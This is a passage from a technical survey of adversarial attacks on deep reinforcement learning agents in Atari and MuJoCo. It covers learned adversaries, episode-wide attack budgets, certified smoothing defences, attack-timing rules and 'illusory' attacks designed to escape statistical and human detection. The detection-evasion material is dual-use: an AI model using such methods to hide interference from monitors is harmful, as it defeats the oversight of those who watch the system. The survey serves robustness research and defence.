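The critic attack and the robust Sarsa attack were both tested against PPO agents in MuJoCo. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the agent scored 4,620 without an attack and 4,589 under the critic attack, which did less damage than random noise. The robust Sarsa attack reduced the score to 914. The critic attack was at a disadvantage because PPO has no Q-function, so the attacker had to use V(ŝ) instead.

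The maximal action difference attack ignores reward and returns to the idea that any action will lower the score if it is wrong enough. This worked well on a humanoid robot, cutting its score from 5,271 to 1,140, almost as low as robust Sarsa did. On Walker2d it only cut the score to 4,469, so even the largest action changes it could find reduced that agent's reward very little.

### Adversaries that learn

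The attacker can also learn the attack by trial and error instead of using formulas. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a second network, the adversary, to attack the agent. At each step the adversary receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the attacker trims to fit the budget. The agent acts on the result, and the adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Any standard learning algorithm can train the adversary. Training requires many runs against the agent but not the agent's gradients.

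The average scores of their PPO agents, with an ℓ∞ budget for each task, were:

| Attack | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | Ant (0.15) | HalfCheetah (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Critic | 1,464 | 3,424 | 4,934 | 5,761 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 268 | 489 |
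| Learned adversary | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |

Earlier attacks made Ant and HalfCheetah stop. The learned adversary made them run backwards, which is why their scores are negative. The comparison slightly favors the last two attacks, because the table gives the best of several settings for each. The learned adversary also did more damage than the others to agents trained to resist perturbations. One such Ant agent scored 2,511 against it, compared with 3,412 against the robust Sarsa attack.

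Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they named this attack because a network only approximates the strongest attacker. Qiaoben and colleagues' two-stage attack later proved stronger on three of the four robots. On Hopper, for example, it lowered the agent's score to 112, compared with 637 for the earlier attack. Qiaoben and colleagues also thought learned adversaries were inefficient for Atari games, where the adversary has to output thousands of numbers at every step.

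The 2021 experiments also separated weaknesses in the policy from weaknesses in the neural network. In a grid world, an agent with an exact optimal policy and no neural network repeatedly walked into a trap when the adversary shifted its observed position by a single cell. The fault lay in the policy, which took every observation as correct. A policy with a small memory, worked out for that particular adversary, earned nearly the full reward. Memory alone didn't protect the robots. An Ant agent with memory fell to a reward of −513 under the strongest attack, while one that also trained against a learned adversary, with a penalty for abrupt changes of action, kept 3,765.

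*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) traces how later research moved from learned adversaries to attacks that exploit correlations over time. He, Yu and colleagues (2026) use both ideas in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker trains a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, on recorded attacks to generate the next perturbation from recent states, actions and perturbations. By default, the transformer looks back over three windows of different lengths to pick up both quick changes and slower trends.

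The "advantage" in the title is a score A for how much more a perturbation damages the agent than is usual in the same situation. It lets the transformer learn from the effective moments in otherwise mediocre attacks. Estimates of A can be wildly wrong for situations missing from the records, so He and colleagues shrink the large ones:

Ã = A / (1 + λ|A|)

Small values of A hardly change, and the magnitude of Ã cannot exceed 1/λ. During an attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match that prediction.

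On Breakout, a DQN agent scored 356 without an attack and 6.6 under this one. Two earlier attacks, the fast gradient sign method and one built on a deceptive policy, had reduced the score to 34 and 6.4 respectively. A PPO agent scored 6.9 under the new attack and 34 under the best earlier one. He and colleagues report an improvement of about 3% over earlier reward-based attacks, which is small partly because those attacks had already removed most of the score. The difference was larger when the attacker had no access to the agent's internals. In that setting, the DQN agent scored 118 under the fast gradient sign method, 41 under the best earlier attack and 28 under the new one.

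The attacks differ more in their effects on defended agents. On Pong, a DQN agent with adversarial training scored 17.9 without an attack, 16.1 under the fast gradient sign method and −10.2 under the new attack. He and colleagues tried three defenses on four kinds of agent. Their attack did the most damage in eight of the twelve cases, and an earlier learned attack did slightly more in the other four. Some newer defenses use diffusion models, which are image generators, to clean up what the agent sees. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, the best of these can withstand norm-limited attacks even when ε is large. One such defense that He and colleagues tested helped more than adversarial training, though their attack still lowered the score.

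The new attack also takes less time, at 1.5 to 2.6 milliseconds per perturbation compared with 4.3 to 9.6 for the paper's version of the fast gradient sign method. These times exclude training.

He and colleagues argue that earlier attacks fall short because each perturbation ignores the ones before it. Theory only partly supports this, since the strongest attacker on a memoryless agent needs only the current state. A record of the past may still help in practice, because an Atari screen doesn't show the game's full state and the network learns from a limited number of examples. In their tests, increasing the number of time windows from one to three made the attack stronger, but adding more had little effect.

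The quality of the recorded attacks mattered much more. The best training data came from episodes in which the fast gradient sign method had cut the agent's score by over 80%. Training on these episodes let the attack reduce a DQN agent's score on Seaquest from 2,385 without an attack to 360. Training on random attacks instead only reduced it to 2,326. Random attacks helped more on Qbert, but the agent still scored 5,021 points, compared with 237 when the attack trained on the best data.

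## How is an attack budget counted over a whole episode?

Most of the attacks described so far perturb every observation and keep each perturbation within the same per-step budget ε. That restricts the change to any one observation, but it leaves open how much the attacker may interfere over the whole episode. Researchers use the word "budget" for four different quantities:

- The per-step budget ε is the largest perturbation allowed in one observation.
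- The attack count is the number of steps at which the attacker interferes. As a share of all steps, it is the attack rate.
- The total budget is one allowance of perturbation for the whole episode, which the attacker may spread over the steps at will.
- The computation budget is the time, or the practice in the environment, that the attacker can spend on finding perturbations.

### Limiting the number of attacks

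Lin and colleagues wrote down the problem for an attacker with a limited count. For an episode of L steps, the attacker chooses a perturbation δₜ and an on/off variable bₜ for every step:

minimise R₁(s̄₁, …, s̄_L) over all bₜ and δₜ

subject to s̄ₜ = sₜ + bₜδₜ, bₜ ∈ {0, 1} and Σₜ bₜ ≤ Γ

Here R₁ is the expected return from the first step, and s̄ₜ is what the agent observes. When bₜ is 0, the agent sees the true observation sₜ. Γ is the largest number of attacks allowed and is much smaller than L.

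The formula doesn't limit the size of δₜ, so taken literally, it would let the attacker replace the whole screen at Γ steps. A limit on the number of attacked steps therefore also needs a limit on the perturbation at each step. In the experiments, the attacker searched for a small perturbation and stopped once its ℓ∞ size fell below 0.007.

Solving the problem exactly is hard because it mixes on/off choices with continuous ones. An attacker can adjust δₜ gradually by following a gradient, but bₜ must be either 0 or 1. Even with the count limit, there are far too many schedules to try. In an episode of 1,250 steps, a limit of 120 attacks cuts the number of schedules from about 10³⁷⁶ to about 10¹⁷⁰. Each schedule also needs its own perturbations, because each attack changes later observations.

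There is a shortcut for environments small enough to list all their states. The Bellman equation for the strongest attacker, from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 work, needs only one addition, the number k of attacks left. Let Q̃ₖ(s, a) be the return to expect when the agent takes action a in state s and the attacker has k attacks left afterwards. Then

Ṽₖ(s) = min { Σₐ π(a | s) Q̃ₖ(s, a), min over ŝ in N(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q̃ₖ₋₁(s, a) }

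The attacker compares waiting, which keeps all k remaining attacks, with attacking now, which leaves k − 1. Including the count in the equation requires only Γ + 1 times as many values as the original equation. Neither equation helps with Atari games.

Lin and colleagues instead used a heuristic that decides when to attack separately from which perturbation to use. It attacks whenever a score for the importance of the moment passes a threshold. A higher threshold leads to fewer attacks but doesn't fix their number, because some episodes contain more important moments than others. Their results therefore give an average attack rate for each threshold, and no episode had a strict limit of Γ attacks.

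### Adding up the perturbations

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, gave the attacker a total budget B for the episode:

√(‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + …) ≤ B

An attack can be limited over a whole episode by treating all its perturbations as one long vector and capping that vector's Euclidean length at B, the total budget. The attacker may use a little of the budget at every step or most of it at a single step.

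The table compares four ways of attacking an episode of 1,250 steps. Each perturbation has an ℓ₂ size of 0.168, the most that ε = 0.001 in ℓ∞ allows for an Atari observation. The last column gives the plain sum of the sizes, another common way to count a total.

| Attack | Size of each perturbation | Root of summed squares | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,250 steps | 0.168 | 5.94 | 210 |
| 120 steps, same size | 0.168 | 1.84 | 20.2 |
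| 120 steps, larger perturbations | 0.542 | 5.94 | 65.1 |
| One step | 5.94 | 5.94 | 5.94 |

An attacker who interferes at 120 steps has an attack rate of 9.6% but uses 31% of the uniform attack's total budget. In general, attacking a fraction f of the steps with perturbations of the same size uses √f of that total. Lin and colleagues' attack did as much damage as the uniform attack while attacking an average of 25% of the steps, which would use half the total budget if the perturbations were the same size.

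If the attacker can instead use the full 5.94 on 120 steps, each perturbation can be about 3.2 times larger. Under a plain sum, using the full 210 on those steps would allow perturbations 10.4 times larger. A comparison between a uniform attack and a selective one can therefore give different results depending on which quantity the researchers hold equal.

Using the whole budget on one observation is also less conspicuous than it sounds. If the 5.94 is spread evenly over the observation's 28,224 values, each value changes by about 0.035, or nine of the 256 brightness levels.

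### Four frames in one step

An Atari agent's input contains the last four frames, so "one attacked step" can mean two things. Huang and colleagues' attacker rewrites all four frames at every step. Each rewrite affects one decision, and the true frames return at the next step unless the attacker interferes again. Kumar and colleagues let the attacker perturb each frame only once, when it first arrives. The altered frame then stays in the agent's memory and affects four decisions in a row.

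If an attacker perturbs 120 frames in this way, the agent makes between 123 and 480 decisions using altered input. The number is 123 if the frames are consecutive and 480 if they are at least four steps apart.

The total also depends on whether it counts frames or stacks. One frame has 84 × 84 values, so moving each by 0.001 gives an ℓ₂ size of 0.084, half that of the full stack. Over 1,250 steps, counting each frame once gives a total of 2.97 instead of 5.94, even though the network's input is perturbed by the same amount in both cases. A value of B is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which one it counts.

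The number of frames an agent reads may also affect how vulnerable it is. In Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, Kumar and colleagues found that undefended agents that read the last five observations were much more vulnerable than those that read only one. Kumar and colleagues thought the larger input probably made the network more complex and so easier to attack. Each perturbation also stayed in the input five times as long, which may have contributed.

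### Spending a shared allowance

Kumar and colleagues designed an attack to suit the total budget. At each step, the attacker considers only actions whose Q-values are well below the best one. It looks for a perturbation that makes the agent choose one of them, and stops as soon as the agent's choice changes, to save budget. If it can induce several of these actions, it chooses the one with the lowest Q-value. If it can induce none, it leaves the observation unchanged and keeps its whole remaining budget for later. After a perturbation δ, the remaining budget is √(B² − ‖δ‖₂²), so a perturbation with an L2 norm of B/2 leaves 87% of B.

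Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared a shared allowance with an equal split. Their attacker alters the agent's actions, such as the thrust of a spacecraft's engines, and leaves its observations alone. In the equal split, each of H steps gets a budget of B/H. With the shared allowance, the attacker works as follows:

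1. Simulate the agent and the environment for the next H steps.
2. Compute the perturbation it would like to apply at each simulated step.
3. Shrink these perturbations until together they fit within B.
4. Apply the one for the current step, subtract its size from B, and plan again over the steps that remain.

The budget covers a window of H steps, and the attacker gets a new one when the window ends. On Lunar Lander, a landing game, with windows of 5 and 10 steps, sharing the budget across the window did more damage in every setting than splitting it equally between steps. With a budget of 3, only the shared version did noticeable harm. Its advantage shrank at high budgets, where both versions were already very damaging.

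In one episode, the attacker stopped interfering with sideways thrust after about 270 steps and concentrated on vertical thrust. The craft had landed, but it took off again and hovered until the episode ended, which used fuel and so lowered its reward. With a budget split equally over time, the attacker could also have favored vertical thrust, but it couldn't have saved budget for the steps where thrust mattered most.

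Planning ahead takes computation. Before each simulation, Lee and colleagues' program replayed every earlier action to bring its copy of the environment up to date. In an episode of 1,250 steps, this would add up to about 780,000 replayed steps. An attacker who could read the environment's current state would avoid nearly all of this work.

Computing time also varies between tasks. Kumar and colleagues' attack took 9 to 10 seconds for a full game of Pong, roughly twice as long as playing it without an attack. For Mountain Car, which takes less than a second to play, the attack took 20 to 44 seconds, partly because the attacker took 100 gradient steps for each observation.

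Learning a strong attack in advance can take more experience than the agent needed to learn the task, as Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. For defenders who only want to know the worst case, they proposed a method that doesn't require training an attacker. It works out which actions an attacker within ε could cause in each state, then uses experience the agent has already collected to estimate the worst return. On the Walker robot, agents trained with this estimate earned 20% more under the strongest attack than agents trained with the best earlier method, and training took about half the samples and time.

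### What a guarantee covers

Some defenses come with a certificate, which is a proven lower bound on the agent's performance against any attacker within a stated budget. Several of these defenses use randomized smoothing, which adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each observation. If the noise is large compared with the perturbation, the agent receives nearly the same distribution of inputs with or without the attacker.

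Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, used a per-step budget. They average the Q-values over many noisy copies of an observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible Q-value and 1 the highest. The agent's choice can't change as long as the ℓ₂ size of the perturbation stays within

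r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.5, for example, r is about 0.042. More noise raises r directly, but it also tends to bring q₁ and q₂ closer together.

If ε is below r at every step, the attacker can't change any action, and in a deterministic environment the return stays the same. Kumar and colleagues objected that a single step where ε exceeds r can make the guarantee on the return useless or impractical to compute. Wu and colleagues handled such steps with a program that works out which other actions the attacker might cause, follows every resulting path, and reports the lowest return it finds. The number of paths can grow very large, and the method needs a deterministic environment. On Pong, it produced useful guarantees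 only for a small range of ε.

Liang and colleagues raised a related objection to defenses that check actions one at a time. In their example, one of two routes home passes close to a bomb. Keeping each action nearly unchanged may be enough on the safe route, but a tiny deviation on the route near the bomb ends in disaster.

Kumar and colleagues' guarantee is for the total budget, and it allows individual actions to change. Suppose the agent, with noise added to its observations, reaches a certain score with probability p when nobody attacks. Against any attacker with total budget B, it still reaches that score with probability at least

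Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

If the noisy agent wins 99% of its games, it still wins at least 91% when B equals σ, 63% when B is 2σ, and 25% when B is 3σ.

The proof had to account for an attacker who watches the agent's actions, infers something about the noise in earlier observations, and uses this to choose later perturbations, which can't happen with a single picture. Kumar and colleagues proved that such an attacker can't push the agent's probability of success below the worst case for a much simpler attacker, who spends all of B on a single number in the first observation. They also constructed a one-step game in which the agent's probability of success is exactly the guaranteed minimum, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming more about the game.

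The formula doesn't contain the number of steps, but episode length still matters if the attacker interferes at every step, because H perturbations of size ε need a total budget of ε√H. With σ = 0.2 and a 99% win rate, the guaranteed win rate is 93% against one perturbation of size 0.168 and practically zero against 120 of them. Wu and colleagues' guarantees for whole episodes also contain ε√H, because they treat the noise in all H observations together.

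A guarantee for one kind of budget often gives only a weak guarantee, or none, for another. An agent that is safe against a total budget of B is also safe against Γ attacks of size ε, as long as ε√Γ ≤ B. But if it is safe only against perturbations of size ε at each step, it may fail against any total budget larger than ε, because the attacker could use the whole budget on one observation.

In Cartpole and in a short version of Pong that ends at the first goal, usually after about 100 steps, Kumar and colleagues' guaranteed score for the smoothed agent was higher than an undefended agent's actual score under attack. For a full game of Pong, the guarantee became useless. The worst case in the proof is a game in which one perturbation can affect all later rewards, whereas a missed ball in Pong has little effect on the next rally. The budget an attacker needs to lower the average result grows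 with the square root of the number of rallies, but the amount of noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

The smoothed agents' average returns under an actual attack were well above their guaranteed minimums. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the minimums were too low or the attack was too weak. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes the lower limit on the same kind of agent's average return directly, by optimization, whereas Kumar and colleagues derived it from an estimated distribution of returns.

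### Does a small count hide an attack?

Lin and colleagues wanted a low attack count mainly to avoid detection, though their paper on timing attacks didn't test whether it helps. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, made detectability itself the limit. Let ρ be the probability distribution of everything the agent observes and does over an episode without an attacker, and ρ_ν the same distribution with attacker ν. The attacker minimises the agent's return subject to

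KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ κ

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is 0 only when they are identical. At 0, no statistical test can do better than guessing whether an attacker is present.

A one-step example shows how this differs from a count. An environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. An ordinary attacker always shows the agent the wrong state, which lowers the agent's expected return from 1 to 0. But the agent then sees state 1 two-thirds of the time, so over many episodes it can detect the attack. A "perfect illusory" attacker shows the wrong state every time the true state is 1 and half the time when it is 2. The agent then sees each state exactly as often as it would without an attack, and its expected return is 1/6.

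The perfect illusory attacker shows the agent the wrong state in two out of three episodes. But an attacker who does so in only a random 10% of episodes can eventually be caught, because the agent sees state 1 in 36.7% of episodes instead of 33.3%.

Franzmeyer and colleagues extended the idea to four control tasks. Their perfect attacker shows the agent a false starting state, using symmetries in the task to keep the starting states looking as varied as usual. It then simulates the environment from that false state with the agent's real actions. Every later observation may be false, but the sequence is consistent with the task's physics. An attacker can therefore interfere at every step and remain undetectable, while a single altered observation may stand out because it doesn't fit the ones around it.

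They also trained attackers to stay below a chosen level of detectability and within a per-step limit on the perturbation. The detector had learned what normal episodes look like, and its threshold allowed false alarms in 3% of cases. It caught two earlier kinds of attack almost every time, but rarely caught the illusory attacks. The earlier attacks did more damage when detection had no consequences. When the researchers counted each detected episode as a failure for the attacker, the earlier attacks scored close to zero and the trained illusory attacks scored highest.

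Ten people then watched videos of Cartpole and of a swinging pendulum. They spotted the earlier attacks with high accuracy, but found illusory attacks suspicious about as often as ordinary episodes. This was a small test with short videos and simple tasks.

These results weaken the case for using a low count as a measure of stealth. But the experiments didn't vary the number of attacked steps, so they don't show how much a low count helps an ordinary attacker. The illusory attacks also require knowledge of how the environment behaves, and Franzmeyer and colleagues assumed that the agent has no independent record of its reward, which might reveal that something is wrong.

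Detection matters most when perturbations are large, because randomized smoothing helps less against them. Smoothing improved agents' performance under attack by 61% on average with a per-step budget of 0.05, but by only 15% with a budget of 0.2.

### Limits proposed in 2025 and 2026

Newer work has tied the limit to the previous step, to an average over many runs, or to the reward that an agent could still earn. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, restrict how quickly the perturbation may change:

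‖δₜ − δₜ₋₁‖ ≤ cₜ, with cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + k‖δₜ₋₁‖

where k is between 0 and 1. The limit on the change grows after each perturbation, so an attack can start gently and build up. With c₁ = 0.1 and k = 0.1, an attacker who starts from nothing can reach a size of 0.1 at the first step, 0.21 at the second and 0.34 at the third. This rule alone would let perturbations grow without end, so Xu and colleagues also keep each one within a per-step budget.

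The rule excludes the on/off attacks that a count limit encourages. If the attacker in this example waits for a critical moment, cₜ stays at 0.1 and the first perturbation can't be any larger. Xu and colleagues used these gradual attacks to train agents that must keep a safety cost below a threshold, such as a cost for dangerous driving. Across four tasks, their training reduced the safety cost under attack by a factor of up to 190 compared with existing methods.

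An average-cost limit is looser. In Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, the attacker interferes during training and makes the agent learn false rules for how the environment changes from state to state. Replacing the true rules X with false rules Y costs C(X → Y), and the attacker must satisfy

E[C(X → Y)] ≤ B

The average is over many complete training runs, each with a fresh start, so no single run has its own limit. For example, if a replacement uses 10 units of the budget and B is 1, the attacker can make one replacement in one run out of ten and none in the others.

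Randomness also makes this attack hard to undo. An agent that knows about a fixed deception may be able to reverse it. Lu and colleagues give the example of a country that wants to hide whether it has a strong air defense. When an enemy sends drones to find out, the country tosses a coin to decide whether to put up a defense, borrowing one if necessary. If the enemy thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance the country had a strong defense, it still thinks so afterwards, even if it knows about the coin toss.

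*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* limits the attack by how much reward remains attainable. For each state and action, let Q be the best achievable return without an attack and Q_w the best achievable return under the strongest permitted attack. An attack preserves a fraction α of the difference if an agent that has adapted to it could still achieve at least

Q_w + α(Q − Q_w)

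With Q = 10, Q_w = 2 and α = 0.3, the agent must still be able to earn 4.4. The actual agent may earn less, because the limit applies to what the best possible response would earn.

Reward-preserving attacks are meant for training robust agents. A fixed ε can be too weak to teach the agent anything in some places and strong enough to make the task impossible in others. On open ground, an attacker could hide nearly everything from the agent, and the agent would still have time to recover. On a narrow bridge the agent has to cross, the same attack would leave it nothing to learn from. The reward-preserving attacker therefore holds back on the bridge, where an attacker limited to a fixed number of attacks would probably use one.

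For neural-network agents, the attacker learns to estimate the attainable return for each perturbation size and sets the size accordingly. Agents trained this way with intermediate values of α withstood a wider range of perturbation sizes than agents trained with a fixed or randomly chosen size, and still performed well without an attack.

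## When in an episode does an attack do the most damage?

Suppose an attacker can interfere at only a few steps of an episode. Nobody can compute exactly which steps are best to attack in an Atari game, so researchers have looked for simpler rules. Under the earliest rules, the attacker computes a single number from the agent's network at each step and attacks when it is high enough. Later attackers predict what a wrong action would lead to, or learn the timing by trial and error.

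### Attacking a tenth of the frames

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Jernej Kos and Dawn Song compared several attack schedules on Pong. They trained an agent with A3C on 42 × 42 pixel greyscale frames until it got the best possible score for a number of episodes. They then perturbed its frames with the fast gradient sign method, using the agent's preferred action as the label.

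They also tried random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and some maximum for each pixel. A maximum of 0.02 hardly affected the agent, while 0.05 severely lowered its score. The fast gradient sign method needed an ε of only 0.001. But in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019), where the attacker can't see inside the agent's network, adversarial perturbations lowered reward no more than random noise did, although they were good at causing a particular action.

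Kos and Song then continued training the agent on perturbed frames. With enough random noise or adversarial perturbation, it learned to resist the fast gradient sign method, even at a larger ε than it had trained on. They called these results preliminary and warned that slower, stronger attacks might still work.

For the comparison of schedules, ε was always 0.001:

- The attacker perturbs every tenth frame and leaves the others alone. This took about 125 attacks per episode and did little damage.
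- The attacker perturbs every frame but computes a new perturbation only at every tenth, reusing it in between. This did as much damage as computing a new one each time.
- The attacker perturbs a frame only when the agent's own estimate of its future reward, V(s), is above 1.4. This took about 120 attacks per episode and did far more damage than the 125 blind ones.

Reusing a perturbation saves nine-tenths of the computation, but the attacker still interferes at every step. An old perturbation evidently keeps working for another nine frames, so the attacker loses little by computing a new one only every tenth frame. The blind attack therefore probably failed because the agent saw nine clean frames after each perturbed one and could use them to move its paddle back into place.

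Kos and Song chose V(s) because it is high when the agent is close to scoring, which is when they wanted to disrupt it. But the agent's next action may not matter when V(s) is high. Once the agent has hit a shot that its opponent can't reach, V(s) stays high until the agent scores, however the agent moves its paddle. V(s) is low when the agent is about to lose a point, even though the right move might still save the point.

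Some of the guided attack's extra damage may also come from attacking several frames in a row. V(s) usually changes gradually from frame to frame, so the guided attacks probably came in runs, while the blind ones always had nine clean frames between them. Attacking in runs of the same length at random times would have shown how much the choice of moment contributed.

### The preference gap

Lin and colleagues based their rule on how strongly the agent prefers one action to another. They reasoned that a well-trained agent has a strong preference when its choice matters and hardly any when it doesn't. Their "strategically-timed attack" uses the preference gap, which is the difference between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions. For an A3C agent, the gap in state s is

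c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

If the agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the gap is 0.88. If it gives them equal probabilities, the gap is 0.

For a DQN agent, the attacker first applies a softmax to the Q-values, as Huang and colleagues did, but divides them by a temperature T:

p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/T)

c(s) = maxₐ p(a | s) − minₐ p(a | s)

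A low temperature exaggerates the differences between Q-values and a high one evens them out. Lin and colleagues set T to 1.

At each step, the attacker uses the true observation to compute the gap. If the gap is below a threshold β, the attacker does nothing. Otherwise, it perturbs the observation to make the agent take its least preferred action. With β = 0, the attacker attacks at every step.

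Lin and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. For each agent, they looked for the lowest attack rate that reduced the score as much as the uniform attack. That rate averaged 25% of steps. They didn't test attacks on a random 25% of steps, so their result doesn't show how much of the reduction in attacked steps comes from choosing when to attack.

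A much lower rate can sometimes be enough. For *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues selected frames by the Shannon entropy of the agent's action probabilities:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain of its action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Unlike the preference gap, it takes every action into account. The attacker could query the agent's action probabilities but could not see its weights, and used a genetic algorithm to choose which pixels to change. Perturbing about 1% of the frames was enough to defeat a DQN agent on Breakout.

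### Strong preferences at harmless moments

The preference gap of a DQN agent depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the agent's Q-values for three actions are 2, 0 and −2. With T = 1, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the gap is about 0.85. If the game's designer divides all rewards by ten, the best way to play stays the same, but the Q-values become 0.2, 0 and −0.2, the probabilities become about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, and the gap falls to about 0.13.

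An attacker with a threshold of 0.5 would attack in the first version of the game and wait in the second, although the moment is equally important in both. Dividing T by ten as well would restore the original gap. Lin and colleagues tried several thresholds for each agent, so their results don't depend on a single one. However, an attacker can't safely reuse a threshold from one game in another.

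The number of good and bad actions also affects the gap. Consider two states with six actions each:

| Q-values | Preference gap at T = 1 | Loss from the worst action |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −10 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.22 | 1 |

The agent has much more to lose in the first state, but the gap is slightly larger in the second. In the first state, the five safe actions share the probability, so none can have more than about 0.2.

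Pong itself has this problem. The game has six actions, but Kos and Song checked them by hand and found only three different effects: moving up, moving down and doing nothing. If two actions both move the paddle up and a DQN agent gives them the same Q-value, neither can have a probability above 0.5. The gap then can't exceed 0.5, even if moving up is the only way to save the point.

An A3C agent's probabilities don't reliably measure how much the choice of action matters either. After long training, the agent may give nearly all the probability to one action even when the others would work almost as well. The attacker also can't calculate the gap for continuous actions, such as a car's steering angle.

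### Predicting the damage

An attack can also do its damage after it ends. In the 2019 black-box experiments, a "time-bomb" attack perturbed a single frame to change what the agent did a set number of steps afterwards, and left every later frame clean. It succeeded more than 70% of the time for every agent and game tested.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the preference gap considers only the current step. For their "critical point attack", the attacker first trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. The attacker also needs a measure of danger, D(s), designed by hand for the task. At each step t, the attacker then does the following:

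1. Predict the state M steps ahead if the agent acts normally, and calculate its danger, D(sₜ₊ₘ).
2. List every possible sequence of actions for the next N steps, where N is no larger than M.
3. For each sequence, predict the state M steps ahead if the agent takes those N actions and then acts normally again. Calculate its danger, D(s′ₜ₊ₘ).
4. If |D(s′ₜ₊ₘ) − D(sₜ₊ₘ)| is larger than a threshold Δ, cause the agent to take that sequence of actions. If no sequence passes the threshold, leave the agent alone and repeat the process at the next step.

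Sun and colleagues describe the attacker as choosing the most damaging sequence, but in their pseudocode the attacker takes the first one that passes the threshold. Because the last step takes an absolute value, a large fall in danger would also count as damage. This matters little if the agent is good enough that wrong actions rarely make it safer.

For Pong and Breakout, the danger measure was the distance between the paddle and the ball, multiplied by the probability that the ball was heading for the agent's edge of the screen. The network predicted the contents of the game's memory rather than the screen, because a predicted screen would not have given the attacker the ball's position directly. Sun and colleagues found that it took two wrong actions in a row to make an A3C agent miss the ball. An attacker using the preference gap needed at least 6 steps on Pong and 5 on Breakout to get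 the same effect.

These counts apply to short stretches of play. Sun and colleagues give attack rates of 9.0% on Pong and 4.5% on Breakout for the preference-gap attacks. Six attacked steps at 9.0% implies a stretch of about 67 steps, and five at 4.5% implies about 111, while Kos and Song's Pong episodes lasted about 1,250 steps. Attacking two steps on Pong therefore probably makes the agent lose one point, and an attacker would have to repeat the attack many times to make it lose a whole game. Comparing these counts directly with the 120 attacks per episode in the earlier experiment would be misleading.

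The difference was largest in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Sun and colleagues measured danger by the car's distance from the center of the road and looked three steps ahead. A single wrong steering action was usually enough to make the car crash or go out of control. With the preference gap, an attacker needed about 80 steps, or 20% of a 400-step episode, to do as much damage. (For this comparison, they trained an A3C agent that could choose between seven steering angles, because the preference gap needs a list of actions.)

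The preference-gap attacker made many of its attacks on a straight part of the road. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the agent earning more reward on straights, which makes it strongly prefer its chosen action there, even though a wrong one does little harm. The critical-point attacker concentrated its attacks on the approach to a corner, where the car was less stable.

When Sun and colleagues tested predicted steering attacks in the simulator, 81.5% of the predictions about critical moments were correct. The threshold Δ also needs tuning. If it is too low, the attacker wastes attacks on small deviations, and if it is too high, the attacker rarely finds a moment to attack. Any value from 9 to 56 worked well on Pong, but the range on Breakout was 23 to 43.

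Listing every sequence also takes much more computation as the attack gets longer. Pong has six actions, so there are 36 possible sequences for a two-step attack and 7,776 for a five-step attack. In TORCS, Sun and colleagues tried 200 steering angles at each step. Looking three steps ahead for each angle takes 600 predictions, plus three for the agent's normal behavior. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a 2024 survey, lists the computation for such attacks as training a model and then running it once per step, which underestimates the number of predictions this attack needs.

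### Learning when to attack

Sun and colleagues also designed an attack that doesn't need a measure of danger. In their "antagonist attack", a second network learns when to attack by training against the agent. At each step, it receives the true state and outputs a number p and a target action. If p is above 0.5 and the attacker has attacks left, the attacker perturbs the observation to make the agent take that action. The second network's reward is the negative of the agent's, as with Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary, which doesn't learn timing.

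The antagonist needed three steps on Pong and Breakout, one more than the critical point attack but fewer than the preference gap method. It also worked on MuJoCo robots, whose actions are continuous. Greatly reducing the reward took one step on Hopper, two on an inverted pendulum, three on Walker2d and five on HalfCheetah. The tasks' rules may explain part of the difference. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the robot can lose all its later reward through one bad movement, whereas a HalfCheetah episode continues after a stumble.

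The four timing rules require different things of the attacker, who also needs a way to compute the perturbations:

| Rule | The attacker interferes when | What the attacker needs for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | V(s) is above a threshold | The agent's critic |
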